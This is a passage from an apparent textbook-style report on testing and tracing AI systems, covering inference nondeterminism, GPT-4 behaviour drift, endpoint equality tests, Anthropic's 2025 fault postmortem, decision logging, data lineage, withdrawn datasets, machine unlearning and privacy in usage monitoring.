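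Once the answers to fixed tasks become public, as happened with GAIA, an agent that looks them up will appear to improve. Replacing some tasks each month reduces this problem, but the new tasks need their own baseline, and the company should keep enough old ones for comparison.

Such tests can be fairly cheap. In *WebPageBench*, one run of 152 tasks with the model Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $17.88, so five runs would cost about $89. Five runs would take about 47 hours with the tasks done one at a time, but the agent can do several at once. If tools disappear as quickly as Liu and colleagues found, a monthly test could leave a broken tool in use for weeks. A simple daily check that each tool still responds would catch most of those failures, and the company could save the full test for updates and monthly reviews.

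## Testing whether results can be reproduced

Rerunning a test reveals a change only if an unchanged system would give roughly the same results, and often it wouldn't. A language model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next, and a company that uses a provider's model over the internet may not know when the provider changes it. These problems also make single decisions hard to investigate. Suppose a shop's AI agent refuses a customer a refund and she complains. The shop reruns her request, and this time the agent grants it. Staff can't tell whether the model changed, the tools returned different data, or the first refusal happened by chance.

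### Three questions about repeating a result

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, has a separate word for each of three questions. Suppose a firm reports that its model answers 90% of tax questions correctly:

| Question | ACM's word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the owner get the same result again? | Repeatability | The firm reruns its test and gets 90% |
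| Can an outsider get it with the owner's materials? | Reproducibility | A university runs the firm's test and gets 90% |
| Does the finding hold with new data or code? | Replicability | The university writes its own questions and scoring program, and gets about 90% |

The definition of reproducibility used so far (the same result from the same system, input and settings) covers the first two questions. ACM once used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them to match other sciences but did not relabel earlier papers, so "results replicated" on a paper from 2019 means what "results reproduced" means now.

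The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, call for systems that are "accurate, reliable and reproducible" to prevent unintentional harm. They describe an experiment as reproducible if the system behaves the same way when the experiment is repeated under the same conditions. This is closest to ACM's term "repeatability", although the guidelines don't specify who repeats the experiment.

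In an essay for the OECD, Gundersen complains that the usual definitions don't specify what may differ between the original experiment and the repeat, or what counts as the same result. When University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model, for example, they used their own patients and their own definition of sepsis, and the model did much worse than in Epic's studies. Calling this a failed replication would leave out what they had changed, which is the most useful information.

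How closely results must match also depends on their use. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* requires results to agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, without differences that would change a paper's main claims. A score of 89% would be close enough to confirm the firm's 90%. A refund decision must match exactly, because the customer either gets her money or doesn't.

### Why the same request can get different answers

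Unlike the original sepsis model, a language model often gives different answers to the same request, even with its randomness switched off. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same request should always get the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the answers still vary.

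Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point, and round after each step, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the other two fours, so the total is 1,000. If one processor instead adds 1,000 and 4 while another adds 4 and 4, the partial sums are 1,000 and 8. These add up to 1,008, which the computer rounds to 1,010. The exact total is 1,012.

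The order of addition, in turn, depends on how many other people are using the service. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch because this is faster. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the size of the batch changes the way the software divides the work. With a single request, much of the chip would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum between processors. With many requests, there is enough work to give each processor whole sums. Users can't control the size of the batch, so when someone sends the same request twice, the software may add the same numbers in a different order.

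Processors working in parallel may finish in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this does not cause the variation in answers, contrary to what many engineers believe. Generating text normally involves no step in which the order of addition depends on which processor finishes first. When the lab's researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last digit. If a server received exactly the same batches of requests again, it would return the same answers.

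A difference in the last digit is usually harmless. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the model's answer depends on that token.

To see how often this happens, the researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The most common complete answer occurred 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

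Both birthplaces are correct, so exact matching exaggerates how much the answers differ in substance. But other evidence suggests the differences can matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size and the number and version of graphics chips (GPUs) can all change a model's answers. The effect is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models in which the best and worst scores from supposedly identical runs differed by up to 70%, which is presumably an extreme case.

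### What it costs to make answers repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, which engineers call batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The software runs more slowly, however, because it can no longer choose the fastest way to divide up the work. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved version.

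Developers adopted the idea quickly. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode for SGLang, a popular program for running language models. A rival program, vLLM, has one too. But serving ordinary customers in these modes is slow. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced its whole batch onto the slower calculations, and the server's output fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why people mostly use repeatable modes for debugging and verification.

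Zhao and colleagues avoid much of the slowdown from batch-invariant calculations by fixing the batch size instead of the order of addition. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in batches of constant size, filling empty places with dummy requests. With the batch size fixed, nearly all the fast standard calculations add numbers in the same order every time, and the researchers replaced the few that don't. For 32 requests, producing the next token took 19.4 milliseconds with the usual software, 88.4 with batch-invariant calculations and 32.6 with CoRun.

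Some existing repeatable modes also don't always give repeatable results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores a model gave every token when the server handled the same text in different ways. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's repeatable mode gave identical scores in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, every repeatable mode tested in vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons of every kind. When the only difference was whether the server read a prompt whole or in pieces, vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 comparisons. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text. Still, a mode's success with one model is poor evidence that it will work with another.

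The researchers' own system, Vosti, gave identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Its computer-checked proof covers far more situations than any test could, but it relies on some components the researchers didn't verify. When generating answers, Vosti is faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than the usual modes of both programs.

Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and Qin and colleagues point out that their definition allows for this. A refund agent that wrongly refuses the same request every time would get a perfect score for outcome consistency. It might still grant the refund to a customer who worded the request differently. CoRun's guarantee is also limited to the same model, settings, chips and software, so an outsider with different chips may get different text. Outsiders can more realistically aim to reproduce the share of correct answers within a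 tolerance.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A repeatable server doesn't make results reproducible if the model itself changes. Companies usually use a hosted model through an API, a connection between programs, and name the model in each request. The provider can change what runs under that name.

The reproducibility of AI results became a public controversy in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether a number is prime. In the final version of the paper, half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

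| Model and request | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, asked only for yes or no | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, asked to think step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked only for yes or no | 50.5% | 60.4% |

The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the request to think step by step. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it classified almost every number as composite (not prime).

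Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mainly from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers often adjust afterwards. The first version of the paper had tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". In their view, neither version could really test for primes, and only the model's usual guess had changed.

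The final version of the paper includes composites, yet the March version of the model still did much better. If it got nearly all the primes right, an overall score of 84% means it also got about 70% of the composites right, which doesn't fit with almost always guessing "prime". The likely explanation is that it could recognise easy composites but not hard ones. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30 and many are even. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with such small factors.

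GPT-4's behaviour on this task therefore got worse, but the scores don't show that it had lost a capability. The June version might have done as well as before if a differently worded request had led it to write out its steps.

The distinction does little to help a company whose product depends on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that changed behaviour can break working software. For example, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's code ran without editing less often in June, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to extra text that the newer version put around the code. A person could ignore that text, but a program that runs the code automatically would fail.

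OpenAI had at least labelled the two versions by date. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more troubling case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Interpreting such results requires knowing how much an unchanged model varies. In Chen and colleagues' checks, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers to another mathematical task changed, far more than such variation could explain.

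### Testing whether an endpoint serves the same model

Several companies may offer the same open model, each at its own endpoint (the address that receives requests). Some save money through quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits and can change its answers. A customer can't detect such a change by comparing answers word for word, because even the original model's answers vary. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) propose comparing whole collections of answers with a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that the endpoint and the original model produce every answer with the same probability.

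The customer chooses, say, 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from the endpoint and ten from the original model. The test compares them using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure described earlier for patient records. Here, the similarity of two answers depends on the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. Suppose two answers from the original model match at 30% of positions on average, two from the endpoint at 38%, and one from each at 28%. Then

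MMD² = 0.30 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.12.

As before, random reshuffling tests whether chance could explain this, but here the customer shuffles only answers to the same prompt.

The researchers first tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked (altered so that software can recognise the model's text). With ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a milder form of rounding that many people consider acceptable.

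In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, and each test cost less than a dollar. They counted a model as genuine whether it ran with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. One of the researchers co-founded Together, but the paper states that the company didn't see the results before publication. For one prompt, the original model continued a book reference in three different ways, whereas all three of Perplexity's answers named the same publisher and year.

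A failed test means that the answers are different, not necessarily worse. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy. A team that cares about accuracy should therefore measure it on its own tasks after a failed test. A customer using a closed model has no original to compare with, but can compare new answers with ones collected earlier from the same endpoint. This can reveal a later change, but not whether the model was genuine to begin with.

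Resellers that claim to offer official models at a discount are a harder case. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combines equality testing with fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's replies with those of known models to identify the model behind it. At one reseller, the endpoints sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official models. The two methods broadly agreed, but only fingerprinting can suggest which model is running, and only equality testing can show a difference on a particular task.

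The paper also warns that passing the test doesn't certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the samples collected. A dishonest reseller could, for instance, send suspected test prompts to the real model. Occasional faults are also hard to catch. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, only about two of 250 answers will be affected, too few for the test to detect.

### Three faults in Claude

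A fault that affected 0.8% of requests really did occur in August 2025. That month, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September, the company traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Requests affected | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
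| From August 5, a routing error sent short requests to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation | New routing from September 4 |
| From August 25, some servers had a wrong setting | Some to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Reversed on September 2 |
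| In late August, new code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler (software that translates code for the chips) | Some to Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most likely next token sometimes disappeared from consideration | Reversed on September 4 and 12 |

The compiler bug again involved rounding and batch size. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could produce different highest-scoring tokens. Anthropic's engineers had worked around this in December 2024. The following August, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

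The routing error was small until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a bad experience throughout while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

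Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, spot checks and small initial releases, but these didn't detect the faults. It explains that its tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, its score varies by about 13 questions by chance. Misrouting 0.8% of the questions affects eight of them. Even if the model failed all eight, it would lose only six or seven correct answers, too few to distinguish from chance.

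Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported, so the engineers investigating often couldn't look at the answers that had gone wrong. They knew complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them with particular changes.

The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. It added checks for unexpected characters, replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, and planned better tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy. Continuous testing could still miss a rare routing error if the test questions are routed the same way as users' questions, because few of them would reach the wrong servers. Sending the same questions directly to each group of servers and comparing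 the results would be more likely to catch such an error.

Anthropic also stated that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or the time of day. The account is unusually detailed, but it comes from the company itself. A customer could test the claim about demand and time of day by comparing answers from busy and quiet hours.

In the GPT-4o flattery case, OpenAI had updated the model. Anthropic attributes its problems entirely to the systems around its models, so a customer who recorded only the model's name and version would have had no sign of a change.

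### What to record so that one decision can be reconstructed

To investigate a disputed refund, the shop needs to have logged more than the model's name. Anything that has to stay fixed for an answer to repeat is worth recording, so the conditions that Qin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues attach to their guarantees are a good starting point. For an agent, the log must also include its tools and the documents it looked up.

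| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact dated version and number format | A general name can refer to a different model next month |
| Prompt | The full text the model received, including standing instructions, earlier messages and memories | The customer's message is only part of the input |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit and the state of the random number generator | At temperatures above zero, the same scores can lead to different tokens |
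| Tools | Versions, every call and every reply | The order system may give a different reply tomorrow |
| Retrieved data | A copy of each passage as the model saw it | The shop may have rewritten its refund policy since |
| Hardware and software | Type and number of chips, the program that runs the model and its mode | They affect the order of addition |
| Result | The answer, the action taken, the time and the request number | A rerun may not produce the same answer |

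Reproducing a predictive model's result requires recording fewer items, but the input still matters. A laboratory may correct a blood result an hour after a sepsis model has used it. To find out why an alert did or didn't go off at 3:15, the hospital needs the patient's data as they stood at 3:15.

With this log, the shop can establish what the agent read, which tools it used and what it did, without running the model again. That is enough to settle many disputes, such as one caused by the order system wrongly reporting that the parcel was never returned.

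Making the model repeat its answer is harder. If the server was running in its usual mode, the shop would also need to recreate the batch, which included other people's requests. Switching to a repeatable mode afterwards would give the same answer on every rerun, but not necessarily the one the customer received. A company that may have to repeat its decisions exactly therefore has to use a repeatable mode from the start, at least for its most important decisions.

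Suppose a shop's AI agent refuses a customer's refund. To test whether the result can be reproduced, the shop can rerun the request 100 times, supplying the recorded replies from the agent's tools instead of calling them again. If the agent refuses the refund 97 times, the refusal was typical of this model with this input. If it refuses 55 times, the customer's result was close to a coin toss, and a person should decide the case. This test works only while the provider still offers the same version of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months.

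A shop that uses a hosted model also usually can't fill in the whole table, because only the provider knows which chips and software handled the request. The shop should at least keep the request number, so that it can ask the provider to look up the rest. The contract should state how long the provider will keep those records.

Such detailed logs create a privacy risk because they contain customers' messages, addresses and purchases. The shop can limit who may read the logs and delete them once the period for complaints has passed. If a customer asks for her data to be deleted sooner, the shop has to find every copy, which requires data lineage, a record of where the data came from and where they went.

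## Tracing data from collection to deletion

Suppose the customer whose refund the shop's agent refused now asks the shop to delete her data. Her account is easy to find. But a contractor may have labelled one of her messages as suspected fraud, an engineer may have copied it into a training set, and the shop may have sent that set to a partner company.

### What to record at each stage

| Stage | What to record | What the shop can then find out |
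|---|---|---|
| Collection | Source, date, the person's identifier and the uses she agreed to | Whether it was allowed to train on her message |
| Labelling | Who or what chose the label, under which instructions, and any correction | Whether "suspected fraud" was a mistake |
| Storage | The location of every copy, who may read it and when it expires | Which files contain her message |
| Training | The version of the dataset, the records in it and the resulting model | Which models learned from her message |
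| Use | The model version and data behind each decision | Which customers those models affected |
| Sharing and reuse | Recipients, terms and any dataset made from this one | Whom to ask to delete their copies |
| Deletion | What the shop removed, from which copies, and which models remain | Whether it has finished |

Each record has to include an identifier that also appears in the next one. Suppose the agent starts refusing refunds to customers who write in Polish. The log of a refusal lists model 14, the training record for model 14 lists dataset 9, and the labelling records for dataset 9 show that one contractor marked 400 Polish messages as fraud after reading poor machine translations. If the training record doesn't list the dataset, investigators can't trace the problem past the model. They can also use the same identifiers to find every model trained on the 400 messages.

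This search points to the labels as a possible cause, but it doesn't prove that they caused the refusals. To test that, the shop can correct the labels, retrain the model and see whether the refusals stop.

If the shop restores a backup made before it deleted the customer's messages, they will come back, so the shop has to keep enough information about her to recognise them and delete them again.

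### Documentation, provenance and lineage

People often use these three words interchangeably, but a dataset can have one without the others:

- Documentation describes a dataset to people who might use it. The best-known form is the datasheet, which covers a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A data card is a shorter summary of the same kind.
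- Provenance is where the data came from and what permission came with them.
- Lineage connects data to whatever people made from them, including other datasets, models and decisions.

A collection of photographs might have an excellent datasheet and signed permission from everyone in it, even if nobody knows which face recognition models were trained on it. A company might also keep a complete log of every file and model when it had no right to take the photographs they are based on.

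Software can record much of the lineage automatically. *SetGo* (2026), a tool for scientific datasets, stores the files and records the processing steps, their inputs and outputs, and the people or systems responsible. Each file has a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the contents change. The tool also connects to software that tracks models, so a scientist can trace a model's output to the training data and back.

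However, SetGo keeps these records for whole datasets, and the shop has to find one customer's messages. Cropping a photograph also changes its contents and therefore its checksum, so somebody has to record which original the cropped copy came from.

Tracing a language model's answer to its source is harder still. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes two methods. If the model looks up a passage before answering, the system can keep an exact link to that passage. If the model answers from what it learned in training, software can only search afterwards for documents that support the answer. The model may have learned the fact from other documents, including private ones the search can't reach.

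### Data cascades

An influential study of what happens without good records dates from 2021. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West African countries. The researchers used the term "data cascade" for a problem with data that compounds and does damage later. Forty-nine of the 53 (92%) had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 (45%) had experienced two or more. The researchers identified four causes:

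| Cause | Share of participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world was messier than the training data | 54.7% | Wind and rain moved the cameras of a system for detecting traffic violations |
| Developers didn't know the field well enough | 43.4% | A model predicted the wrong poaching sites because its data left out most attacks |
| The people collecting data had other priorities | 32.1% | Field staff left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
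| Organisations documented data poorly | 20.8% | A robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed the format |

The 92% is not the failure rate of AI projects, because the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and relied on their memories, and people who have worked in a field for several years will usually remember at least one failure. The examples are more informative. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, and by then nobody could reconstruct from memory what had happened. One team studying marine life had kept notes so detailed that they included the time of a lunch break, which helped the team diagnose a fault and save much of its dataset.

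More recent interviews suggest that tracing has become harder as models take over more of the work. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, more than half of them in car-making and other safety-critical work. One wanted to trace problems from "decision to model to data". But when a single model turns camera images directly into steering, engineers can't inspect the steps in between, so they have to find the cause of a problem by experiment. Responsibility was also divided among teams that looked after individual data sources, models or checks. No one was responsible for the whole chain, and a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

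The participants also described problems with agent memory, a kind of data that older records don't cover. A coding agent began to respond strangely because its memory had become corrupted, and it recovered only after someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. The fault was not in any source dataset. Only three participants discussed agents' memories in depth, so this is an early sign of a problem and doesn't show how common it is.

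### Audits of training data

Many teams train on data that others collected, so they depend on records they didn't make. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections for fine-tuning language models, which means training them further for particular tasks or behaviour. On the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, more than 70% of the datasets had no specified licence. The team reduced this to 30% by searching papers, code repositories and the collections themselves. In many cases, then, the dataset's author had stated a licence that was lost as others copied and repackaged the data.

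Wrong licences may be worse than missing ones, because they give users false confidence. The auditors found that 66% of the Hugging Face licences they analysed were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and the listed licence was often more permissive. For example, if someone combines two datasets that allow commercial use with one that doesn't, and labels the result "commercial use allowed", a company that downloads it has no reason to suspect a problem. The auditors applied the strictest licence they found for each dataset, but even that may not be enough, because the dataset's author may not have owned the text they licensed.

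The initiative later audited websites' consent in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) and other media in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024). Such audits need public data, but developers of the largest models publish little of their training data.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the duty began on August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027. From August 2026, the EU's AI Office could check compliance and demand corrections, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever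 is greater. The Commission will not audit the training content itself, but it can act on complaints.

One aim of the summaries is to help people exercise their rights over copyright and personal data. Whether people can do so depends on how much detail providers give. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), from researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, offers a framework for judging that detail. Even a good summary only outlines where the data came from. A photographer might learn that a provider collected images from a website she uses, but not whether the model learned from her photographs or which later models the provider built on it.

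### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

When a dataset turns out to be harmful, its creators can withdraw it. Withdrawal is a good test of lineage because it works only if it reaches everyone who has a copy.

DukeMTMC contained video from eight cameras on the campus of Duke University in 2014. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), the people in the footage had not consented to this use. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of photographs for face recognition. The creators withdrew both in 2019 after critical reports. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, then examined about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something made from it:

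| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| Original dataset | No copies found | On two public archives |
| Derived datasets with original images | 2 still available | 5 still available |
| Collections of trained models on GitHub | None found | 20 still available |

If the sampled papers were typical, researchers used the two datasets roughly 370 and 270 times in the year after their withdrawal. The true numbers are probably higher, because Peng and colleagues kept finding derived datasets missing from their list and didn't count uses outside published research.

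Most of this use went through derived datasets. Researchers used DukeMTMC-ReID, which consists of cropped images for recognising the same person on different cameras, far more than the original. Licence restrictions were also often dropped. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but only three of 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on the dataset passed on that restriction. The other 18 had licences that permit commercial use. It is unclear whether a dataset's licence legally binds a model trained on it, and some developers said in online discussions that people simply assume it doesn't.

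The withdrawals were also poorly explained. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken the dataset down because "the research challenge is over", and left filler text on the dataset's website. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research rules, but not through an official channel. A researcher who downloaded a derived dataset in 2020 could easily have been unaware of any objection.

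Later evidence on whether use has declined is weak. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the earlier 21. But it relied on Google searches for the dataset's name and the word "GitHub", which would miss any project that doesn't mention the name prominently. *Exploring the Social Life of Data* (2026) describes a more thorough method, in which a language model reads the full text of papers and separates those that used a dataset from those that only mention it. The software keeps the supporting passage so that a person can check the decision. This method would make published uses much easier to find, but it would miss a company that trains a product on the data and publishes nothing.

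Some people who share the concern about harm criticise withdrawing datasets. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards because it does little about the underlying problems. Withdrawal can also prevent outsiders from studying data that deployed models have already learned from. A reasonable compromise is to stop public downloads but keep a page that gives the reason, the licence and a list of derived datasets, and to let approved auditors see the data where the law allows.

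### LAION-5B

*Multimodal datasets* audited LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web, and reported pornography and hateful stereotypes. Its successor, LAION-5B, had more than five billion entries, each with a caption and a link to an image. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 3,000 of these links led to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the non-profit that created the dataset, took it down and in August 2024 released a cleaned version without 2,236 suspect links.

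The dataset contained only links, so withdrawing it did not remove any images from the web or from the computers of people who had already downloaded them. Anyone with an old copy could delete whatever was missing from the cleaned version, but only if their copy still had the original links.

Models trained on LAION-5B were harder to recall than the dataset itself. People had already downloaded early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which were trained on parts of LAION-5B, and built many other models on them. The company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other copies stayed in circulation. Deleting a few thousand of the dataset's billions of links didn't change these models. Those links may have had little effect on what the models can produce, but nobody can establish that from the links alone.

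### Why deletion leaves a trace in the model

For example, suppose a hospital's model predicts how long patients will stay by averaging five past stays of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 days, which gives 6 days. The patient who stayed 18 days asks the hospital to delete her record, and it does. The model still predicts 6 days until somebody recalculates the average. Anyone who knows that prediction and the other four stays, which total 12 days, can also work out hers, since 5 × 6 − 12 = 18.

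Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never received the deleted data. This is easy for an average. The hospital subtracts 18 from the total of 30, divides by four and gets 3 days. It is harder for a neural network because training adjusts the network's numbers in many small steps, and each step depends on the ones before it.

Exact unlearning gives the same result as training again without the deleted data. The obvious method is to retrain the whole model, which is slow and expensive if the model is large. A cheaper method is to divide the data into, say, 20 equal parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their predictions by majority vote. To delete one record, the company retrains only the model trained on it, using 5% of the data.

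This method saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. Deleting thirty records scattered at random will affect about 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% of the parts, or 16 of the 20. Each model also learns from less data, which usually makes it less accurate. Exact unlearning of this kind depends on lineage, because the company must have divided the data before training and recorded which part each record went into.

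Approximate unlearning trains the finished model a little more, for example to make the unwanted text less likely while preserving the model's other abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but the result only resembles a model that never received the data, so the developer has to test how close it is.

### How to test unlearning

The best way to check whether a model has unlearned deleted records is to compare it with a model retrained without them. Suppose the original model gave the correct answer for those records with 99% confidence, and the retrained model does so with 70%. If the unlearned model's confidence is 95%, much of the records' influence remains. If it is 20%, the developer has overcorrected, because unusually poor performance on certain records reveals that somebody wanted them removed.

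Retraining a large model just for a test costs too much, so testers look for traces of the deleted data instead. In a membership test, they try to tell deleted records from similar ones the model never received. If the unlearning worked, they should be right only about half the time. Testers can also reword their questions or alter the model to see whether the deleted information comes back.

In work presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a language model's usefulness. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After quantization, which rounded the models' numbers to 4-bit precision, they retained 83%. This is probably because these methods change a model's numbers only slightly, to protect its other abilities. For example, if unlearning moves a number from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place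 turns both into 0.5 and undoes the change.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tried a different test in 2024. They took models that had undergone unlearning, retrained them on some of the removed facts, and then asked about others that couldn't be deduced from the first group. Accuracy on this second group returned to 88% of its original level. The models could not have learned those facts from the retraining, so the information must still have been in the models.

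How much this matters depends on the purpose of the deletion. A provider that keeps its model on its own servers controls the rounding and any further training, so approximate unlearning and a filter on the answers may be enough to stop users from retrieving the information. If the provider lets people download the model, anyone can repeat these tests. If a person has a right to have her data's influence removed, hiding the information from users doesn't meet her request, whether or not the model can be downloaded.

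### Personal data in monitoring logs

Monitoring adds to the data that a company has to trace and delete. When people or other models grade stored conversations, the grades are new personal data. If a reviewer marks a customer's message as possible fraud, the company now has a record about her that she never supplied.

The simplest protection is to keep less, but a monitor without details can't find much. Anthropic's attempt to manage this trade-off is Clio, a system for studying how people use its Claude models. (The company now calls it Anthropic Insights.) Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four safeguards, which apply in this order:

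1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details. A long exchange about one man's debts in a named town might become "asks how personal bankruptcy works".
2. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
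4. Another check by a model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.

Analysts then see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect using 5,000 conversations. They counted text as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. Such information appeared in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries from the first step and none of the group descriptions. A model made these judgments. It had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, and an error rate of about 2% is too high to measure a rate of 1.5% precisely. The models that write and check the summaries may also miss the same details, and the researchers acknowledge that failures at different steps could coincide.

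### What privacy costs in detail

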